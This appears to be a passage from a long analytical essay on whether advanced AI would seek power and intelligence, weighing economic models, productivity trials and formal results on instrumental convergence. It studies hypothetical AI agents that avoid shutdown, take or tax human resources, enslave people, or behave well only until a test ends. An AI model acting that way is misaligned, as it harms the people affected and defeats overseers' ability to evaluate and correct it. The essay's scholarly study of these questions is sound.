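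Some readers think Amodei concedes too much. A commenter in the discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided, and complained that he neglects AI far beyond the level of a Nobel laureate. Amodei considers this in a footnote. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what the better AI can do.

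Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes François Chollet as saying that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, there is little left to improve. If he is right, *S* cannot go from 1 to 100, so the experiment in the table can't happen and the elasticity matters less. Chollet allows that machines will have other advantages over people, such as speed and memory, and an agent that thinks a hundred times faster may get much of what a larger *S* would have given it.

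### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people who worry about superintelligence conflate capability with power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and hold that it is what matters for working out a technology's effects. In their view, capability is only one source of power. People have become powerful through tools and institutions, while their brains have stayed much the same. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, identifies this as the main point of disagreement. People who worry about superintelligence assume that more capable models will almost inevitably be more powerful, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not.

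Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In the production function, a system that rewrites itself raises *S* but does not directly change the other input. They also argue that many tasks leave little room for improvement, however skilled the system is. Raw computation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess. In forecasting elections, however, they think trained teams with simple tools already get nearly all the accuracy that the available data allow, and they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better.

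Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* describe some of the outside limits. A product that works 80 percent of the time may be useless for work that needs reliability. Organisations have to change their routines before they benefit from a new tool, as factories did when electricity replaced steam. And models have already learned most of what they can from the internet, so further learning has to come from practice in the world, which took decades for self-driving cars. He also reports that while perhaps 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

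The usage figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and slow adoption is not good evidence about an agent acting for itself. A hospital may take ten years to approve a system that could have done the work in the first year. That delay reflects the hospital's power over the system, so it supports the distinction between capability and power. But it is weak evidence about how easily skill can substitute for specific assets, because the system was not allowed to do the work.

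The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will begin to improve itself within about two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. But with an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed *K*, even an enormous *S* gives an output of only 2. The project therefore has to assume either that great skill replaces outside assets or that it creates them quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny both. There is now a great deal of evidence that AI is improving fast, but both sides could accept all of it and still disagree about these assumptions.

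In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that power comes mostly from having the trust and authority to get many people to cooperate, and only a little from clever planning. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, which is close to how Bostrom and others use the word, then the most intelligent people in history were dictators. Most people would say instead that dictators had authority and others obeyed them. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although many people like him helped make Britain an empire.

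This kind of authority is an extremely specific asset. A head of government's power rests on millions of people regarding one office as legitimate, and a rival could not gain that legitimacy by seizing the office building. However, the Trevithick example also supports the other side, because it shows skill producing power for a group. A commenter on Patel's essay argued that a person who understands physics and a person who understands politics have to find each other and agree to cooperate, whereas thousands of copies of one AI system, with the same goals and both kinds of understanding, could just work together.

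The commenter is probably right that copies would need less trust among themselves, so for them skill and computing power might replace much of what firms and governments do to make people cooperate. But copies would still need the trust of everyone else. A customer would trust a thousand copies no more than one, and perhaps less after learning how many there are. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in the ordinary commercial way, which would mean acquiring customers and suppliers one after another, roughly as fast as people decide to do business with them.

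### Taking what does not yet exist

A powerful AI that needs things people make might take them, but according to the lost-value objection, taking them destroys much of their value. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, extends this objection to goods that nobody has made yet, which an agent cannot take.

Henry Thompson, an economist, imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and puts no weight on human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own. He considers situations in which people are progressively weaker. In the first, governments can still punish theft, and the AI buys its zinc as long as punishing it would cost people less than the theft. In the second, nobody can punish the AI, but people can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory, which gives the local AI a reason to take less. In the third, there is no rival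 to move to. The AI can take everything now, after which people will make little zinc, or take a share each year and leave them enough to keep producing.

Suppose taking everything yields 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while a steady tax yields 40 a year. Let δ be the AI's discount factor, the value it places today on a unit it will receive next year. If δ is 0.9, the tax is worth 40 / (1 − 0.9) = 400 and taking everything is worth 100 + 90 = 190. If δ is 0.5, the tax is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110. The tax is worth more whenever δ is above (100 − 40) / (100 − 10), or two-thirds.

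The fourth situation is the hardest for people because the AI can deal with them only once and so has no stake in their future.

1. People decide whether to make a large surplus of zinc or only as much as they need to live.
2. If they make a surplus, the AI takes all of it. They can foresee this, so they make only what they need.
3. The AI now has three options. It can take the little there is, leave people alone and spend its effort elsewhere, or pay in advance for zinc that people will make later.
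4. If people accept the payment and then make nothing, the AI takes what little they have. They do better by keeping the bargain, so they deliver.

Suppose that stealing the small stock of zinc is worth 5 to the AI, that its effort would earn 30 elsewhere, and that bought zinc is worth 50 on delivery. If β is the discount factor for the wait, the AI pays in advance when β × 50 is at least 30, so β must be at least 0.6. Thompson's general condition is β ≥ *I* / *E*, where *E* is the value of trading and *I* the value of ignoring people. When this holds, even a far stronger agent will pay people it could rob, because they have too little worth stealing until it pays them.

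Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is impatient. He expects a digital system to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups. This is less certain than he suggests, because a system has good reason to care mostly about the near future if its developer plans to replace it soon, or if it thinks people may soon find a way to stop it.

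The model also fails if the AI can replace human producers, which connects it to the argument about elasticity. An AI that learns to make its own zinc raises *I*, the value of leaving people out of its plans. If *I* rises from 30 to 48, the AI will pay in advance only if β is at least 0.96. If *I* reaches 50, the trade isn't worthwhile however patient the AI is. Thompson doesn't model this case, but he addresses it in a footnote using comparative advantage. He argues that even if an AI were better than people at everything, each hour it spent on zinc would be an hour not spent on something more valuable, such as designing spacecraft, so it should leave the zinc to people.

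Under comparative advantage, such an AI could gain by trading with people as they are. But people use land, energy and food that the AI might want for other purposes. If the energy that supports one zinc worker would run a machine that makes twice as much zinc, the AI gains by taking the energy. People cannot protect land and sunlight by threatening not to produce them, because both already exist. Amodei thinks comparative advantage will keep people employed for some time, until AI is cheap and good enough at nearly everything.

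Thompson says that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal but might do great damage through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm. It is not clear what they would pay with, since an agent that needs nothing from people has no use for their goods.

Another gap in the credit version is that the AI can steal, buy or walk away, but cannot force people to work. Thompson discusses slavery only in his conclusion, as a form of the third situation, and argues that a patient owner would feed, treat and educate its slaves to keep them productive. This would protect people much less than the credit version does, where they can get paid by threatening to stop work.

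The model shows that strength alone does not make taking things by force profitable when the valuable thing is future work by people who can refuse to do it. How long this protects people depends on how long AI systems need their work.

### Customer support and programming

Researchers have not directly measured the elasticity of substitution between general skill (*S*) and specific assets (*K*). Several have given people an AI system and recorded what they produced while their other circumstances stayed much the same, which roughly amounts to raising *S* and holding *K* fixed.

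The most encouraging result for substitution comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). A software company gave more than 5,000 customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Some agents got it earlier than others, and the economists compared how many problems agents solved per hour with and without it. According to Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, output rose by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for the least experienced agents. Highly skilled and experienced agents gained very little. New agents with the assistant reached in about two months a level that took others more than six.

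The assistant replaced several months of experience on the job, which is a specific asset by most definitions, but it did not rely on general skill alone. Its developers had trained it on the company's own support conversations, including those of its best agents, so one specific asset, the record of what good agents had said, replaced another. The company still supplied the product, the customers and the people who sent the replies.

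Catrinescu's paper is a theoretical model of what happens to firms as AI companies capture more of their knowledge. It divides the knowledge not yet captured into two parts. AI companies can learn one part from their many customers. The other part is specific to a single firm and concerns things like its clients, its old computer systems, its regulator's habits and the reasons for past decisions. Catrinescu assumes that this second part keeps changing and that only the firm's own senior staff can put it into a form AI can use. If so, even a very capable outsider would lack some of the local knowledge it needed, because no one had written it down.

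*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment on people with a great deal of such knowledge. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

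The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the rest. The likely causes METR lists include the size of the projects, the developers' familiarity with them, and unwritten knowledge about project practices that the AI lacked. The slowdown was worse on tasks the developers already knew well. These results fit a low elasticity, since the models' ability to write good code in general did not make up for not knowing the project.

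A second METR study, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, did not reproduce this result. In February 2026, METR reported that the ten developers who had returned from the first study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks both probably understate the gain, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had kept out of the study some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It considered the data too unreliable to give the size of the effect and began redesigning the experiment.

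The programmers had lost none of their local knowledge in those months. One plausible reason for the change is that the newer systems could read through a project and work out its conventions. In that case, the systems had begun to use general skill to acquire the specific asset they lacked, which would be the mechanism Amodei describes. The selection problem makes it impossible to say how far this had gone.

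### From code to software that people use

Programming is only one stage of making software, and gains there can shrink or disappear at later stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads (summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

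These figures allow a rough calculation, if one treats coding as *S*, everything else that goes into a release as *K*, and the two percentages as describing the same developers. Coding has risen from 1 to 2.8 and output from 1 to 1.3. With equal weights, this implies an elasticity of about 0.3, lower than the pessimistic row of the table. But an elasticity of 1 would produce the same result if coding had a weight of only about a quarter. One pair of numbers is not enough to tell whether skill is a poor substitute for the other inputs or coding was never a large part of the work. Output has a ceiling in the first case but keeps growing with skill in the second.

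The calculation also treats code as if it were general skill, when code is only one product of that skill. Someone also has to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for releasing it, and a more capable AI might do much of that too. Downloads are harder to increase because they also depend on users' limited time and attention, a complement that skill perhaps cannot create. A developer with better tools can win users from another, but if all developers have the same tools, total downloads need not grow.

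### Novices in a laboratory

Physical work should be the hardest test for a system that can offer only words and images. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together represent a standard virology workflow. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The experiment ran from June to August 2025.

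Of those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. The difference is well within what chance would produce. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks and came closest to a statistically significant advantage in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a small harm to a large benefit.

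Language models of that period scored very well on written questions about biology, so the trial is a fairly clean case of high *S* combined with low *K*. The novices probably lacked manual practice and the ability to notice when a culture is going wrong, and they did not gain these from eight weeks of advice. The comparison group could search the internet, so the trial measures only what AI added to internet access. The models also dated from mid-2025, and there does not seem to be a comparable trial of the much stronger ones released since. An AI that could watch through a camera or operate the equipment would be a different treatment.

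### Short trials and the long run

These experiments provide little evidence about the long run because they lasted only weeks or months, and over such a period people do their old jobs with a new tool. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The larger gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades. Producers can generally replace one input with another more easily when they have longer to rearrange everything else, so an elasticity of 0.3 over a few months is compatible with a much higher one over twenty years.

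The participants were also people using AI for their employers' purposes or their own. An AI system pursuing its own goal would lack some things they took for granted, such as a login, a bank account, hands and a manager who would answer questions. The trials therefore overstate what general skill can do without such assets. They also understate its speed, because a person who reads every suggestion works at human speed, and a system acting alone would not have to wait.

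Skill does not always gain from the passage of time either, because using it can deplete the resources that complement it. Programmers used to post their questions on Stack Overflow, a public website, and the first language models were trained partly on the answers. Catrinescu reports that the site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models, but it sped up after ChatGPT appeared, because programmers could ask a model instead. This saved each programmer time, but together they largely stopped adding to a stock of knowledge that had made the models useful. AI companies must now get that knowledge in other ways, such as paying experts to write it down or letting their systems learn on the job.

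## Whether an agent would seek more intelligence

Even if general skill transfers between tasks and can, given time, produce whatever machinery a goal requires, agents might not try to get more of it. Thorstad sees a gap in Bostrom's thesis here, because an ability can be useful for nearly every goal even if few agents find it worth pursuing.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also separates the two claims in *Instrumental Divergence*. In a draft of the paper, he writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take and he might fail anyway. An ability that an agent could gain without giving anything up is always useful in the weaker sense, but he points out that the same is true of birthday candles and a talent for dancing the Macarena.

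An AI system that is deciding whether to improve itself already has considerable skill. Its decision depends on what a further improvement would add and what the system would have to give up to get it.

### What one more improvement is worth

Suppose an agent faces a decision with one right answer. It gains the whole stake if it chooses correctly and nothing if it doesn't. It now chooses correctly 80 percent of the time, and it could raise this to 90 percent by giving up 2 units of value. If the stake is 100 units, the improvement raises its expected gain by 10, from 80 to 90. If the stake is 5 units, the expected gain rises by only 0.5, from 4 to 4.5. The improvement is worth more than the 2 units only when the stake is above 20.

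The table adds three more improvements and an agent with a stake of 30. Each improvement halves the agent's error rate and costs another 2.

| Stake | 80% to 90% | 90% to 95% | 95% to 97.5% | 97.5% to 98.75% | Improvements bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0 |

Greater accuracy is useful to all three agents, since each would accept every one of these improvements if it were free. But the agent with the most at stake buys only three, stopping at 97.5 percent accuracy, while another buys one and the last buys none.

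More intelligence can be worthwhile to an agent even when the stakes are small, if it faces many decisions. If the agent with a stake of 5 expects to face ten such decisions, the first improvement is worth 5 to it and the second is worth 2.5, so it will make both. Becoming more intelligent may also take time. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If she stopped to enhance her own mind, the milk would arrive later.

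Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would find such costs very low. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about Sia's desires. That answer is too hasty, because for most goals, an agent gives up less of what it would otherwise have done if halving an error rate takes a minute instead of a year. In the table, cutting the cost from 2 to 0.05 would lead all three agents to buy all four improvements.

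Bostrom makes a related point about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that it had counted correctly and that each one met the specifications, becoming very slightly more confident each time. It would keep acquiring resources to do this as long as acquiring them had no downside and it had nothing better to do. So the case for convergence is strongest when improvement takes almost no resources, because when it takes many, agents with different stakes will seek different amounts.

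### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom qualifies his claim about cognitive enhancement. Which abilities help an agent depends on its final goals and situation, and in some situations it would rather not have more of them.

An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence. Suppose the agent with a stake of 100 can consult an adviser who is right 95 percent of the time and charges 1. It ends up with 94 on average if it follows the advice, and 88 if it instead pays to improve its own accuracy to 90 percent. If it already follows the adviser, that improvement adds nothing. But the agent still needs enough judgment to tell which advisers are reliable and whether they have any reason to mislead it.

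Intelligence also takes effort to acquire and resources to run. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Software can face a similar trade-off. Suppose the agent with a stake of 5 makes ten decisions an hour, and improving to 90 percent accuracy would double the time each one takes. Its hourly gain would fall from 40 to 22.5, so it should refuse the improvement even if acquiring it took no effort.

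Some kinds of rationality may be useless to a particular agent. An agent might believe that the chance of rain tomorrow is 60 percent and that the chance of no rain is also 60 percent. A bookmaker could sell it two tickets for 0.60 each, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't, so the agent would spend 1.20 and collect exactly 1. Philosophers use such "Dutch books" to argue that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Bostrom replies that an agent that meets no clever bookmakers, or never bets, loses little by keeping its beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. This weakens Omohundro's argument that self-improving agents will repair such flaws, since a flaw that nothing exploits may not be worth repairing.

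An agent may also want to remain ignorant, either for its own sake, like a reader who avoids hearing how a detective novel ends, or for strategic reasons. Gallow describes a case of the strategic kind, though he uses it to compare theories of rational choice. In it, Sia wants only paperclips. Yesterday, people who never make mistakes analysed her program and predicted whether she would hand over one paperclip today. If they predicted she would, they gave her 100.

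If Sia doesn't know the prediction, she may reason that handing over a paperclip would be good news, because it would mean that she already has the 100. She hands one over and ends up with 99. If she knows the prediction, handing one over can only leave her with one fewer, so she refuses. The predictors foresaw this, so they gave her nothing. Gallow shows that an agent who reasons this way would give up 90 paperclips to stop anyone telling her the prediction, since she would still end up with 9 instead of none.

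The same reasoning would give Sia grounds to refuse an upgrade that let her work out the prediction herself. An agent that could commit in advance to handing over the paperclip would not have this problem.

Such cases are rare among people, who cannot read one another's minds. Bostrom notes that the usual proof that information never has negative value assumes that agents are not transparent to each other. Developers can copy an AI system, run it thousands of times and observe what it does, so this exception may matter more for AI systems than for people. The resources needed to gain intelligence and the availability of expert advice are still likely to matter more often.

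### A theorem about agents that already choose perfectly

The best-known formal work on instrumental convergence concerns power instead of intelligence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one. A reward function assigns a reward to every state and plays the part of a final goal. They define the power of a state *s* as

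power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

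Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of such a number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers a copy of every option that another offers, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, among all the ways of reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many give more power to the first state as give more power to the second.

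They also prove that, under some conditions on the environment, it tends to be optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost can do nothing afterwards, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

A more powerful position is not always worth the time it takes to reach. In one of their examples, an agent that goes north can reach three final states. Going north-east gives access to only two of them, but by a shorter route. North leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), yet the agent should go north only if the third state is the best, which happens a third of the time; otherwise north is a detour. Self-improvement can be a detour in the same way, as it would be for the agent delivering milk.

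The theorems describe optimal policies, which already choose the best action for an agent's goals, so more intelligence couldn't improve the agent's choices. It seems to follow, though Turner and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, that extra intelligence can have value in their main model only as a state that opens options. For example, an agent might gain a lot of power by moving to a state in which it knows how to make computer chips, but it might also gain a lot by moving to one in which it owns a chip factory, and the theorems give no reason to prefer the knowledge.

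An appendix to the paper is more relevant to this question. Turner and colleagues observe that some choice of ticket would win the lottery, but it would be odd to say that a person therefore has the power to win. So they define a second kind of power, which depends on how well the agent actually chooses.

In their example, an agent could end up in any of five final states. If it knows nothing and acts at random, its power is 1/2, again with random rewards between 0 and 1. If it learns how to reach three of the states, its power is 3/4, and if it learns how to reach all five, 5/6. Power in this sense rises as the agent gets better at choosing. But the last gain is only about 0.08, and it would be extremely hard to get, because each of the two remaining states requires one particular action out of 10^(10^10). An agent that searched at random would almost certainly never find either.

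Turner and colleagues don't prove that an agent would choose to improve itself in this way. Bostrom expects agents to recognise more reliably what would help them as they become more intelligent, so an agent that chooses badly may be the least able to see that better judgment would help it, even though it has the most to gain.

### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow tests Bostrom's list of convergent goals more directly. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, could want anything. He represents Sia's desires by giving each possible outcome a number for how much she values it, and picks the numbers at random under three conditions: every outcome is equally good on average, each is as likely to be better than average as worse, and knowing how much Sia values some outcomes doesn't help predict how much she values the rest.

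Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one of any two actions. So if her only options are to upgrade herself or not, she is as likely to prefer upgrading as not.

With three or more actions, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose between two actions with certain results and an upgrade to herself that is equally likely to lead to any of ten results. The value of each certain action is a single random number, which can easily be very high or very low. The value of the upgrade is the average of ten random numbers, which is usually close to the middle and so is rarely the highest of the three. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, Sia will choose each certain action about 37 percent of the time and the upgrade about 26 percent of the time. Gallow proves that each of three actions has at least a 25 percent chance of being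 chosen, so the upgrade is close to the minimum.

He denies that cognitive enhancement is convergent mainly because it "seems to leave more up to chance", since Sia doesn't know which choices she will make once she is cleverer.

He finds two other biases. Sia will tend to preserve her present desires, as Bostrom expects, and to make choices that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize on any one of ten days, and taking it ends the game. Nine of her ten possible plans begin by waiting, so she has a 90 percent chance of waiting on the first day. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources.

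One reader objected that none of Gallow's models includes actions like those on Bostrom's list. Gallow answered that he wanted results that hold for all decisions rather than a model of one in particular. But general results can't settle what happens when an action has the effects that people expect of an upgrade. Suppose Sia has 100 possible plans, and 90 of them begin with an upgrade because only a cleverer Sia could carry them out. Any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, but the best of all 100 will begin with an upgrade about 90 percent of the time, just as the best plan in the prize example usually begins with waiting.

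An upgrade may therefore attract Sia because it makes more plans available to her, and deter her because it leaves more to chance. When a reader described a decision in which these two biases conflict, Gallow replied that he had no idea which would be stronger.

His assumption that Sia's desires for different outcomes are unrelated also makes upgrades look worse than they are. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one. If the ten possible results of the upgrade are similar, Sia will value them similarly, and their average will no longer be close to the middle. If she values all ten equally, she is as likely to choose the upgrade as either of the other actions.

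### Free improvements and costly ones

Tarsney also assumes that nobody knows the agent's goals, but his result is more favourable to self-improvement because he considers what it enables an agent to do. He counts self-improvement as a way of gaining information, since a more intelligent agent can learn more from evidence it already has. The agent can also ignore what it learns and act as it would have before, so a free improvement never takes away anything it could previously achieve.

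In the accuracy example, an agent that is right 80 percent of the time can bring about the right answer with a probability of 0.8. It can lower that probability to 0.2 by always doing the opposite of what it thinks best, or reach any value in between by choosing at random between the two methods. After the improvement to 90 percent accuracy, its range is from 0.1 to 0.9. Any agent that cares how the decision turns out will prefer the wider range, whichever answer it hopes for.

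Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that offers everything the alternative does and something more. If the option's range is wider in every direction, the agent will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

He admits that real choices rarely meet these conditions, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. A sacrifice or a risk is enough to break the pattern. Suppose an agent can have an ordinary result for certain, or attempt an upgrade with a 50 percent chance of the best result (worth 1), a 40 percent chance of the ordinary one and a 10 percent chance of the worst (worth 0). An agent that is easy to please and values the ordinary result at 0.95 will decline, because the upgrade is worth only 0.88 to it, while one that is hard to please and values the ordinary result at 0.05 will accept, because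 the upgrade is worth 0.52.

This is why Tarsney's ranking of options by power is only partial. It includes improvements that require no sacrifice but leaves out many that do, where the choice depends on the agent's particular goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. That exception applies to Bostrom's strongest case for cognitive enhancement, the first superintelligence, but not to a world like the present one, where even the strongest agents have rivals and pursuing power is risky.

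### Whether random goals describe real systems

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem does not establish the kind of convergence that would support fears of catastrophe. The theorem most directly implies that agents will avoid shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will also accumulate resources at others' expense. A claim that agents will seek more intelligence would need a further argument.

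He also doubts that counting options is a good guide to behavior. Suppose someone replaces the shutdown state in the model with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent can move about freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it over anything else. Perhaps most agents would then enter it, in which case people could contain a dangerous AI system by offering it a Dreamland. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and treat them as one. In that case, the number of states an action opens is a poor guide to whether the agent will take it.

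This criticism also weakens the reply to Gallow that used 100 plans. The claim that 90 of them begin with an upgrade depends on how finely one divides the plans. If 85 of the 90 differ only in the order in which Sia visits her suppliers, she may see them as a single plan.

Thorstad's deeper objection is to the idea that an agent could easily have had different goals. He would help an old lady cross the street and would not rob her. If the values he gives to these actions were swapped, he would prefer to rob her, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming a robber, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random. Developers don't shape a system's values at random either, since they select its training data and environments, however imperfectly.

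The objection applies equally to Gallow's claim that cognitive enhancement is not convergent, since he also relies on random desires. If a company trains a system to write better AI software, the system may try to improve AI because its training rewarded that, regardless of what most possible agents would do. But training can also make a system reluctant to do anything its users haven't asked for.

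Gallow concludes that the dangers of AI are hard to identify by armchair reasoning, and he calls for careful empirical work. The accuracy example suggests an experiment in which researchers give a model a series of tasks and offer to sell it extra computing time or a stronger assistant. If the model seeks capability as a means to its goal, it should buy the help when the stake is 100 and decline when the stake is 5. If it bought the help every time, the cause would be something else, such as a habit from training. The experiment would also have to cover several goals, because a preference that appears with only one of them would not be convergent.

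### Gans's paperclip maker

The economist Joshua Gans has modelled whether a paperclip-making AI would acquire skill at gaining power, which he treats as a separate ability. His argument has four steps.

1. The AI wants only paperclips, and the number it can make depends on the resources it holds. In the model, stronger agents can take resources from weaker ones.
2. The AI is good at making paperclips but not at gaining power. To get that ability, it has to build or switch on another AI that specialises in gaining power.
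3. The new AI would be stronger than its maker. If it wanted power for its own purposes, it could take the resources that now go into paperclips.
4. The paperclip maker therefore faces the same control problem that people face with AI. If it can't solve that problem, it expects fewer paperclips from building the new AI, so it refrains.

Gans's conclusion depends on how much the paperclip maker stands to gain. Suppose it now makes 100 paperclips a day, and building the new AI would raise that to 1,000 if it kept control and cut it to zero if it lost control. Building is then worthwhile whenever the chance of keeping control is above 10 percent. If success would bring only 150 a day, the chance must be above two-thirds. An AI with modest prospects will therefore refrain much more readily than the kind people worry about, which could take over a large part of the economy.

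The main reply to Gans is that one system may do both jobs. With enough general skill, it could learn to negotiate, trade and outmanoeuvre its rivals while keeping the goal of making paperclips, so it would have no separate agent to control. Leading language models already combine many abilities in a single system, and developers don't build a new agent with its own goal each time they add a skill.

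The reply assumes that one system can combine these skills, and some of the evidence about specialisation casts doubt on this. Gans's argument holds if skill at gaining power requires a differently designed system, but it fails at the second step if a paperclip maker can learn that skill itself. A generally skilled agent thus has less reason than a specialised one to refrain from seeking power, so its generality removes one of the obstacles to its becoming dangerous.

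### How self-improvement can change an agent's goals

Even a system that does both jobs has to change itself to improve. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this gives an AI system the same reason for caution that people have, because the improved version might have different goals and would be more capable than the version that made it. Cognitive enhancement may therefore threaten goal-content integrity, another item on Bostrom's list. Gallow's results support caution, since he finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and none towards enhancement.

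The accuracy example can show how much risk of goal change an agent should accept. Suppose again that the stake is 100 and the improvement raises accuracy from 80 to 90 percent, but now its only drawback is a probability *p* that the agent's goals will change. If a changed agent achieves nothing by the original agent's standards, improving is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × 90 is more than 80, so *p* must be below 11 percent. If a changed agent would work against the original goals and cause a loss of 100, the limit falls to about 5 percent.

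The limit also falls as the agent becomes more capable. Going from 98 to 99 percent accuracy is worthwhile only if *p* is below about 1 percent. Risks add up over repeated improvements too, so an agent that accepts a 5 percent risk ten times has a 40 percent chance of losing its original goals. A capable agent that cares about its goals should therefore become more careful as it improves, unless it also gets better at controlling the changes.

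The size of *p* depends on how the system works. PlaNet keeps its prediction model separate from its reward model, so an engineer could improve the prediction model without changing the reward model. In a large language model, training adjusts the same parameters that produce both its skills and whatever goals it has, so an improver can't easily change one without risking changes to the other.

A software agent has some protection because, as Bostrom notes, it can make exact duplicates of itself. It could upgrade a copy and compare the copy's choices with its own before handing over control. But a more capable copy with different goals might notice the test and behave well until it was over. People test new AI models in much the same way and face the same difficulty.

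An agent might also risk a change in its goals because not improving is dangerous. Suppose that if it doesn't improve, there is a 30 percent chance that a rival will overtake it and leave it with nothing. Not improving is then worth 56 instead of 80, and the agent should accept a risk of up to about 38 percent that its goals will change. If it expects its owner to retrain it soon anyway, it has even less to lose by improving.

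*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. Its argument is that once an agent has given up a goal, it no longer has a reason to take the means to it, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. Even if this is right about what counts as irrational, an agent that wants paperclips now and can foresee that an upgrade would lead to fewer of them still has a reason to decline the upgrade. Bostrom himself allows that agents will sometimes change their goals on purpose. For example, an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will trade with it.

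The goal-change argument applies only to some ways of becoming more capable. An agent can get more thinking done without altering its program by running it on faster chips or running more copies. It may find this safer than redesigning its own mind, even if a redesign would use fewer resources for the same gain. Agents that are careful to preserve their goals may therefore seek computing power before they seek a better design, and other agents and people also want the chips and electricity this requires.

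## Whether the AI or its owner holds the skill

A company usually owns the chips that a leading AI system runs on. It also owns the system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the system does. Employers don't own their workers' skills in this way, and Becker's theory depends on that fact.

Becker called it misleading to compare training with research, as earlier economists had. They thought a firm that trained its workers helped its rivals for free, like a firm that develops a process it can neither patent nor keep secret. Becker argued that inventions without patents or secrecy are "fair game for all comers", whereas property rights in skills are "automatically vested" in the person who has them.

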